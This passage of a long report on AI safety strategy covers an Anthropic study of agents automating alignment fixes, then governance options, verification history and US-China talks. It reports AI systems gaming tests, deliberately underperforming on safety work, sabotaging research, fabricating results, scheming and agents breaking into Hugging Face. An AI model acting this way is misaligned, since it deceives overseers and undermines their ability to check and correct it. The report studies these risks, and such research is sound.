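| "Number-go-up" | Whether a precise measurement improved | Raising a model's score on a test |
| Normal science | Whether experiments and mathematics support the claim | Finding out why a model behaves differently when watched |
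| Conceptual research | Mainly by thinking about it | Deciding whether evidence from weak systems applies to much stronger ones |

He is optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science, but less optimistic about the conceptual parts. Philosophers and futurists, who do similar conceptual work, have a poor record of reaching agreement.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

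In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic tested AI agents on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They asked the agents to train ten known kinds of bad behavior out of small open-weight models.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research. Then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. If it approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could build on one another's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

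The score measures how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a method closes. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test fails to improve. They discarded methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The table shows the best remaining results.

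| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, against its own knowledge | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised | 67% |
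| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
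| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading methods also improved all ten behaviors on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. They mostly still worked in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked toward only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. That suggests developers need several different tests of a failure before they can trust an automated fix for it.

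Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. With up to eight hours each, they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed about 10% of the gap, while the agents closed 67%. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

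The comparison favors the agents because they could try something, see the score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts on noisy tests, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct, but they see it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Cost is one reason, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers received $150.

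In a further experiment that came closer to the proposed loop, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of AI capability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a slightly weaker model did most of one step of the loop. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Petri was used both to guide the work and to judge it. The experiment also covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the resulting model was as well aligned overall as the released one.

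Automation is easiest for known, measurable failures. A test score shows whether a fix works, so an agent can't succeed just by persuading a reader. The experiments are also short. In 48 hours, an agent can run dozens of half-hour experiments but can't finish one that takes three days. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when AI agents work for days on their own, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. One version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), but the other version's narrower title summarizes the results better.

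Anthropic had already tried agents on a less settled problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers there too, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

### Research that looks right but is not

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as inferring from test results how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to try, or combining many pieces of evidence that share a weakness.

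Suppose five studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same assumption and are misleading only when it is false, the chance is 20%. Copies of one AI system have the same training and are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand studies by copies may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

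Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons people may miss the errors. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to that model that it is being tested. Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model doing worse than human researchers, including fabricating something and ignoring a correction.

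Human scientists make mistakes too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the decades before it was corrected, but if developers deploy a misaligned system because of a mistaken assessment, they may not get a chance to correct it.

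Carlsmith replies that we can start with research that people can check. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on the checking methods, such as ways to detect scheming or to use AI to help people judge other AIs' work. People could then use the improved methods on conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues agree that training agents on easier tasks and using AI to help with supervision are the leading options, but they think progress on the hard tasks has been minimal so far. They also point out that even routine work, like designing a test, involves many small judgments that affect the larger conclusions.

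Neither argument rules out automating alignment research, but the two sides disagree about how far people can trust the final safety assessment, which requires the hardest judgments. Until that assessment is more trustworthy, it makes sense to let agents find fixes and to keep people responsible for deciding whether a new generation is safe.

### Sabotage and deliberate underperformance

An AI system's work needs much stricter checking if the system may be working against its operators. It could plant subtle errors, or do excellent capabilities research and poor safety research. Better checking would catch some of this but would not reveal good ideas the system withheld. Developers have already caught AI systems gaming tests and holding back on safety work. Anthropic's study found gaming in a small share of its runs.

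Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem. Scheming may not arise in the systems people want to use. If it does, developers may be able to detect and remove it. Failing that, they could try to get useful research out of a scheming system, which he calls "quite scary" because it would depend almost entirely on checking the research. The last option might work for something like the August study, where a separate program computes the score, but it would be reckless for a safety assessment that people can't check.

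### A sweet spot that is too brief

The sweet spot may not exist, because AI systems might become able to overpower people before they can do much for safety, or at about the same time. It may also pass too quickly to be useful. If capability grows so fast that the sweet spot lasts three months, researchers would hardly have time to set up the work before the next generation of AI systems arrived.

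AI can help to build the defenses that widen the range. People can also slow down inside it, but that requires the restraint that automated research was partly meant to replace. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks the amount of time available will still matter even if AI does nearly all of the alignment work. Developers therefore still need restraint, though faster research reduces how much.

### Whether companies would use AI for safety

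Companies may also use AI labor to make their models more capable. An agent that can raise a safety score can probably raise a performance score, and customers pay for performance. AI may become good at capabilities research first because that work has more metrics to optimize. Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that capabilities research needs judgment too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem of checking AI research. But they might solve it only after a burst of AI progress had used up most of the time for alignment.

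On investment, Carlsmith says he has no fancy answer, and that people have to put in the work and make the time. The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, which would address this more directly than relying on goodwill. Regulators would have to watch for companies that relabel ordinary product work as safety, since some work, such as training a model to follow instructions better, can serve either purpose.

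### Whether people have to make the breakthrough first

Leahy and colleagues, as Carlsmith quotes them, object that plans to use AI systems to align their successors never pay "the cost of alignment", because at some point the problem gets solved without anyone saying how. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, go further. By Carlsmith's account, they think even human geniuses are not smart enough to solve alignment, which is why they propose the long pause and the enhanced researchers described earlier.

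The critics have a strong point that an AI system able to solve a problem beyond the best human researchers may also be able to overpower them, so people would need to have aligned it already. A plan that relies on AI help therefore depends on finding a system that is useful for the problem but not yet that dangerous.

Carlsmith's main objection to MIRI's alternative is that it would take too long. He expects that enhancing human brains biologically would need more than a decade of restraint, because researchers would have to make the method work, the enhanced people would have to grow up or adapt, and they would still think at human speed. Copying a human brain into a computer would avoid some of these delays, but he thinks researchers are still far from doing it. If a restraint agreement can last only a few years, such a plan would probably not succeed in time. He also notes that enhanced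 people might seek power themselves.

He also thinks experiments by AI agents would be worth doing even if MIRI is right that the problem is too hard for them. If one approach after another failed in ways people could check, governments would have better evidence for the long pause MIRI wants.

In the August study, agents found, without any breakthrough, fixes that worked on known failures. This is evidence against the claim that AI labor is useless until people solve alignment. But the critics' deeper worry is about systems far smarter than the people checking them. A fix that works on today's models, even on models slightly stronger than the one that found it, is weak evidence about such systems.

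## Starting from a crude agreement and strengthening it

Another way to start, despite this circular dependence, is to sign an agreement that today's tools can support and use it to build the means for a better one. The first agreement can be crude because it is mild and asks for little that anyone would want to cheat on, so it takes little political will. It can also be crude because it is blunt, like an order to switch everything off, which takes little measurement. Current proposals for AI differ considerably in which kind comes first.

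### The nuclear tests of 1988

The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests capped their size at 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for 16 years, although both said they would respect the cap. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the tremors that reached distant instruments, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The estimates were unreliable because rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries tremors better than rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produces stronger readings abroad.

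In December 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to let their scientists measure each other's bombs, which led to the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an American explosion on August 17, 1988, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for a Soviet one on September 14. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. They could then compare that figure with the tremors from the same blast, which helped them calibrate the older seismic method.

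In June 1990 the two countries signed new rules that let each side take such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, so the rules had little to regulate. The contacts between scientists proved more useful. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later credited the experiment with opening the way for American and Russian laboratories to work together on securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

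The experiment took eight months to arrange, even though the governments had agreed on the cap long before, both had working instruments, and the visitors learned little about the bomb beyond the size of one explosion. Engineers could try something similar with AI. Each country would run a declared training job in one of its data centers while the other's engineers measured the power supply and compared their readings with the declaration. Neither country would have to limit anything, and the engineers would learn whether power meters can check such declarations outside a simulation.

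### Amodei's sequence

Amodei starts with a mild step, placing evaluators inside a company. This takes one willing company and capable evaluators, so Anthropic could do it without other companies. The later steps need other companies and then other governments to join, and outsiders must be able to verify that each participant keeps its commitments. Amodei adds that the three steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

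Anthropic has since begun working with its evaluators. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving evaluators some access, but thinks neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. If that is right, the easiest step in the sequence is already producing less evidence than the next step needs.

Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, and Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to need government support. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply.

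thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept another for its real decisions. Auditors would therefore have to compare a company's reports with what it does, which again depends on their access.

Some of this is now happening without a law. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. We will know fairly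 soon whether the companies keep these small promises, though none of them slows any company down.

Amodei supports cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports. In his November essay, he welcomed the planned hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is about the weakest commitment two governments can make. He still opposes a pause, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Other governments would learn from his answer where the sequence of agreements is heading, and they may hesitate to take the first step without knowing that.

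### Limits inside the United States

The AI Futures Project lists its domestic proposals from easiest to hardest to enforce. Lifland and colleagues would adopt them roughly in that order, but would use only one of the two rules on minimum shares and older models.

| Option | Rule | What auditors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power in use serves outside customers | That nothing else is running |
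| Minimum shares | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | That the customers are real and the research is public |
| Older models | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | The company's estimated risk stays below a limit | How dangerous the company's work is |

The pause is a blunt measure that takes almost no preparation, but it requires a government willing to stop the industry's research overnight. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap. Companies could use the time to stockpile training data, and people would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

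Under the minimum shares, a company would have 5% of its computing power left for building stronger models. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. A company that now spends half its computing power on stronger models would be cut to the equivalent of 10%, a fifth of what it had. It could try to get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

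Publication also means auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, since a company gains little from capabilities work that it has to share with its competitors. But if companies had to share too much, researchers might avoid experiments on their best models for fear of revealing trade secrets. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the publication rules worked.

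The rule on older models is more restrictive when AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every 196 days, the older model can handle tasks more than a third as long. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict little. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or secretly train its successor to share its aims.

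Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best option if done well, because it rewards a company for making its work safer, not just slower. A company that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it, whereas a limit on computing power would let the company keep running it. But the ceiling depends on the judgment of outside assessors, whom companies would press for low estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to prove than a false count of chips.

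The mildest version of this is a pilot. The team disagrees about whether to slow AI sharply today, but all of them want the government and companies to try moderate pacing now, especially a safety share of 5–20%. Even a trial without enforcement would teach auditors how to check whether companies comply with a limit. The auditors would need access to the companies' internal records, which Amodei's first step would provide.

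They also describe how a weak commitment might grow without a government. Once all the companies trust the same risk assessments, each can lower its own risk a little and watch whether the others follow. One company that goes back to racing can end the arrangement.

Domestic pacing would help prepare people for an international agreement, but it would do less to develop the equipment the agreement needs. Inside one country, auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties may be enough to enforce the rules. A foreign state can tamper with hardware and silence its whistleblowers, so a treaty needs devices such as network taps. Engineers would have to develop these separately while the domestic rules were in force.

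### Plan A and its critics

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China make a hurried stopgap deal before either has serious rules at home. Data centers then get equipment that lets them serve users but not train new models, and eventually the two countries require all AI research to be public. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

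The stopgap agreement requires two governments that already fear AI more than they fear each other. It could also require shutting down most AI chips for a time if engineers don't have the equipment ready.

Full research transparency would also help with verification. If everyone published, inspectors would have less secret work to look for, a company would gain little from a discovery that its competitors could read about the same day, and more people could judge whether the work is safe.

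On LessWrong, one critic argued that this is exactly the wrong thing to publish, because limits on large data centers will not help if researchers find and share a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and station Chinese researchers in American labs and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each could run it in secret. Such a deal would hold only if each government refused to use the method even though the other could be using it undetected, and a government would have to fear AI far more to do that than to sign the deal.

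How much this matters depends on whether small groups can find such a method. A third commenter doubted that they can, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, limits on computing would also slow that progress. Another commenter would end the data center construction that the plan continues and heavily restrict the supply of chips. He thinks this could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Fewer chips would also mean less unused computing power if the agreement collapsed.

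### MIRI's halt

MIRI's draft treaty would instead start with strict rules and relax them as researchers come to understand AI better and inspectors become able to check more. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, in extreme cases, by destroying the violator's infrastructure.

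If engineers spent ten years on inspection tools and got nowhere, Amodei's sequence would still leave the world with evaluators and a hotline while AI kept improving, whereas under MIRI's treaty most AI development would still be illegal and people would be going without its benefits. Which failure looks worse depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. MIRI's team thinks it likely, so it wants the strict rule to stay in place if nothing else works.

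However, the draft would require governments to accept at the outset about as much as other plans require at the end. MIRI's research on verification supports some smaller measures, such as declaring chips and letting inspectors count them, which would be equally useful for a halt or a milder deal. The AI Futures Project includes a much longer stop, Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A, and a member of the team wrote that Plan S might even be better.

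### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have so far taken only mild steps. U.S. and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) therefore mistakenly describes a meeting in September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue. The Geneva meeting did not lead to regular talks. Bishop proposes that officials now meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups active in between.

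At the September summit, the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the first country's government could use the channel to say quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. Settling those questions would be progress toward a stricter agreement, because officials would need the same definitions to write one.

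Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted more from the September dialogue. It urged both sides to begin discussing explicitly how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

On November 10, Bessent outlined his plans for the dialogue. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. The Chinese account of the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

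The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported the next day covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It is weaker in form, though, because no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details or date. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes talks easier for him, but that an AI arms control treaty remains very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

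### Weak deals that stay weak

A first agreement can remove the pressure for a stronger one. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and the superpowers then tested underground for nearly three decades. A working incident hotline could have a similar effect if it made AI accidents less frightening without making them less likely.

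The Montreal Protocol became stricter over time. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their date up to 1996. Stricter limits became easier to accept because the protocol required regular reviews of the science and manufacturers were finding substitutes. Limits on AI would probably get harder to accept, because a country gives up more by holding back as the systems become more capable.

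Governments can try to settle the later steps in advance, when they are easier to agree on. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. If both sides agreed now that a particular test result would trigger a particular limit, they would not have to start new negotiations in a crisis. They could still dispute whether the warning sign had appeared, or refuse to apply the limit.

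China also has to gain something from each step. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If every new limit comes with tighter chip controls, China has good reason to agree to nothing beyond the hotline.

Time is also short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's observation that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build infrastructure and trust. The 1988 experiment suggests that technical steps can go quickly once leaders want them. But it came 14 years after the two countries signed the cap, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

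### Cheating in the first years

Cheating is easiest early on, when inspectors are new, their tools are crude and nobody has a reliable count of the chips. But if the first limits are mild, countries also have the least reason to cheat then, because they would gain little by it. The greater danger is that a country hides chips in the early years and uses them once the limits become strict.

Suppose a country keeps 5% of its chips off the first inventory, and three years later a strict agreement lets each side use only 5% of its chips to build stronger models. If the country's total has not grown, the hidden chips double its effort. If the total has doubled every year, the hidden chips equal only about 0.6% of it and add about an eighth to the effort. Chips hidden early matter less as the total grows, unless the country keeps hiding new ones, and they matter most under an agreement that also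 stops the growth. MIRI's treaty would face this problem from its first day, so an accurate count of chips is worth having before anyone agrees to a limit.

### Conduct that inspectors can never check

Better tools will not detect everything. A researcher can think of a more efficient training method without using any chips, and no meter will record it. Inspectors also can't see from outside whether an officer weighed an AI system's advice before approving a strike or just clicked a button. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding.

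Such promises can still be worth making if each side would want to keep them anyway. Neither government gains from a war that a machine started by mistake, and each can train its own officers to prevent one without inspecting the other's. But a country could gain a great deal by breaking a promise not to pursue a secret breakthrough, so governments would have to make cheating less rewarding, for example by limiting the chips needed to turn a secret idea into a powerful system.

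## Whether the circular dependencies rule out a strict order of priorities

Amodei would start with evaluators inside companies, MIRI with a treaty, and others with alignment or defense. If each of the three routes depends on another, that rules out only one of the several senses in which a route could come first.

### Four things "first" can mean

Someone opening a restaurant applies for the alcohol license first because it takes six months, but puts the kitchen first in the budget. Staff have to finish the safety inspection before they serve anyone, and a week before opening, the owner's next free hour may be best spent looking for a second waiter. These priorities are consistent because each comes first in a different sense.

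| Meaning of "X comes first" | What decides it | Effect of a circle of strict dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| X starts earlier | Lead times | None, if X has a first step that needs nothing else |
| X gets the larger budget | What X costs and what it achieves | None |
| People must finish X before starting anything else | Strict preconditions | Nobody can follow the rule |
| X deserves the next unit of effort | What a little more work would add now | None, but the answer changes over time |

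If nobody can finish alignment without some coordination, nobody can follow a rule to finish alignment before starting on coordination. If alignment, coordination and defense depend on one another in a circle, the same problem arises for all three. This argument holds only if the dependencies are strict at every level of ambition. If only the alignment of superintelligence needs a treaty, researchers could still finish a more modest kind of alignment before any talks begin.

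If progress on one route speeds up another but isn't required for it, finishing one route first is possible but slower than working on both at once. Suppose alignment takes 12 years in a race and 8 years under restraint, and governments need 2 years to arrange the restraint. If researchers finish alignment before governments begin negotiating, they need 12 years. If they wait for the restraint before starting, they need 10. If they work while governments negotiate, they complete a sixth of the job in the first 2 years and the rest in 6.7, or about 8.7 years in total.

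The rule also assumes that people can finish alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that they can't. Human values differ and change, partly because of AI, so what systems should be aligned to keeps changing. No procedure can determine in every case whether a sufficiently general system meets an alignment requirement. The paper adds that systems that are each aligned may still do harm together. Großmann therefore criticizes MIRI's demand to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" for treating safety as a problem with a final solution.

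The mathematical results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and leave room for checking narrower systems. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for "justified confidence" that development can resume without a catastrophe, which is less than a guarantee covering every situation. But if Großmann is right that alignment needs continual upkeep, it will never be finished, so building defenses can't be put off until it is.

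Where the next dollar should go depends partly on how much each route already receives. If companies spend $1 billion on alignment research and $10 million on inspection devices, another $10 million would increase spending on alignment by 1% but double spending on devices. The devices may be the better use of that money even if alignment matters far more. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar argument about preventing accidents and preparing for them. It grants that societies probably spend too little on prevention. But because prevention will sometimes fail and companies' safety policies tend to neglect preparation, the next unit of effort may still achieve more in preparation.

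### What each order takes for granted

The case for putting alignment first can be set out in four steps:

1. A very capable misaligned system is dangerous no matter who builds it.
2. An aligned system could do much of the remaining work, such as repairing software and designing inspection tools.
3. Researchers will align such a system before somebody else deploys a misaligned one. (This relies on coordination.)
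4. Therefore alignment should come first.

*AI Alignment Metastrategy* contains a plan of this kind. Researchers develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents until they can propose alignment methods with high confidence. They test the theory in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and revisit it when a test reveals problems. The tests become more ambitious until the researchers are ready to deploy an AI system that defends the world. The author expects the plan to fail mainly if less careful research that "we failed to stop" produces a misaligned system sooner. The plan could work without stopping such research only if the researchers had a very long lead, which no leading American company has.

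The case for putting coordination first relies on the other two routes:

1. Justified confidence in very capable AI could take decades of research.
2. Developers in a race will not wait that long.
3. Governments will see enough danger to agree to stop, and they will be able to keep models and secrets from leaking to anyone outside the agreement. (This relies on alignment research for evidence and on defense for security.)
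4. Therefore the means to stop AI development should come first.

MIRI's researchers weaken the third premise by separating the ability to halt from the halt itself. A government that worries only about terrorists still has a reason to help build an off switch, even if it doubts that AI could escape control. But their open questions include how to persuade different countries of the risks and how to secure model weights and research secrets. They also list "not a complete strategy" among their proposal's drawbacks. People would still have to use the time a halt provides to solve alignment.

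Defense-first needs an assumption about speed:

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the leading developers agree to.
2. Society can harden itself faster than attackers gain new capabilities. (This relies on coordination to slow the attackers' tools, and on alignment for any defense that runs on trusted AI.)
3. A society that stays ahead can survive both misaligned systems and broken agreements.
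4. Therefore defense should come first.

Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI scenarios, thinks keeping defense ahead of offense may require governments to slow offensive AI together. In that case, defense faces the same obstacles as an international ban. Companies that follow profits also can't be expected to favor defensive technology on their own. The group suggests defense may work better as a complement to another strategy than alone.

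The defensive plan in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explicitly relies on alignment, since one of its three parts is safety measures such as checking that AI systems are aligned. The paper also notes that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI does not, and that hostile AI may need to win in only one area. MIRI's team rejects defense as a main strategy because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. There is little evidence that society could stay ahead, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

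### The case for keeping an order

A defender of strict priorities can accept all this and reply that the three routes don't depend on one another equally. Trustworthy AI would help negotiators, but they can start without it. An agreement with a rival state may be close to indispensable for making superintelligence very safe. If we ignore dependencies that are merely helpful, people who think alignment is hard may be left with a sequence in which engineers build inspection devices, governments use them to agree on limits, and researchers use the time to solve alignment. The first step doesn't depend on the later ones, because the devices need security engineering, not aligned AI.

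This is the best argument for an order, but it doesn't support any of the three usual ones. The order it supports starts with a small part of defense and doesn't include masks or software patches. People could still work on alignment during the earlier steps, as in the example with the two years of talks. Governments that already fear AI enough to switch most chips off could skip the devices, so coordination would come first again.

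Some first steps don't depend on the other routes. A government can stock masks, a company can give evaluators access, and two countries can count their chips. Work can therefore begin despite the circular dependencies, but all three routes have such steps, so they don't determine which route should come first.

Another way to defend an order of priorities is to rank tasks by how much they achieve per unit of whatever is in shortest supply. Suppose a minister has six months to spend on AI. A treaty would reduce risk by 10 points and take five months of the minister's time, while a law on DNA screening would reduce it by 4 points and take one month. The law achieves 4 points a month and the treaty only 2, so the minister should start with the law, although there is time for both. If only five months were available, the treaty would be the better choice, because after the law the minister would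 have nothing as valuable to do with the other four months. Each scarce resource produces its own order, so this ranking has no bearing on what alignment researchers should do, since they need hardly any of the minister's time.

People and organizations can also have strict priorities even if the field does not. Suppose one team could produce 10 units of alignment research a year or 2 of work on inspection devices, and another could produce 3 of either. If both divide their time equally, they produce 6.5 units of alignment research and 2.5 of inspection work. If each specializes in what it is relatively best at, they produce 10 and 3. An alignment laboratory can therefore reasonably always put alignment first, provided somebody else is working on the devices.

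### Near or distant, easy or hard

The best order of priorities depends heavily on how soon very capable AI will arrive and how hard it is to align, and nobody knows either. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies on these two questions.

- Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep careful developers ahead, and those developers use aligned AI to protect everyone else.
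- Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over or closely directs AI development and races to a dominant position.
- Under a global moratorium, countries together slow or stop the development of the most capable AI until it is safer to continue.

They call timelines of less than 5 years near and those of more than 20 years distant. On their ten-point scale of difficulty, today's methods are enough at levels 1 to 3 and experimental methods are enough at levels 4 to 7. At levels 8 to 10, the problem requires fundamentally new methods or has no solution. They assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference among them.

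| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is near | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is extremely near | Moratorium |
| Very capable AI is distant | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

When alignment is hard and AI is near, it doesn't matter who wins the race, since the winner can't control the result. If AI is decades away, researchers may find new methods and governments may learn to cooperate, so SammyDMartin and colleagues see less need for drastic measures. But ten years may not be enough, and they generally still favor a moratorium with AI ten years away if alignment is nearly impossible. They think the cases of moderate difficulty need the most further study.

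None of the three strategies is simply alignment-first, coordination-first or defense-first. Cooperative development, for instance, uses rules to gain time for defenses that run on aligned AI. We can still test the three orders on the same four cases.

| Case | Alignment first | Coordination first | Defense first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and easy | Adds little, if developers use the methods they have | Reduces the risk of war, but a halt delays benefits | Deals with misuse, the main danger left |
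| Near and hard | Runs out of time | Could provide the missing time | Works only against weaker systems |
| Distant and easy | Adds little | Is less urgent | Works, with time to do it well |
| Distant and hard | Makes good use of the time | Prepares for a later halt | Limits damage in the meantime |

Coordination looks like the top priority in the near and hard case, alignment in the distant and hard one, and defense in the two easy ones. These are judgments, and somebody who fears war more than misuse would put coordination first in the near and easy case too. But it is difficult to fill in the table so that the same order is best in every case.

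Forecasts don't settle which row applies. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a blog post on AI strategy, adopts Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) by the end of 2029. The five-year period that SammyDMartin and colleagues counted as near ends at about the same time.

### What the critics said

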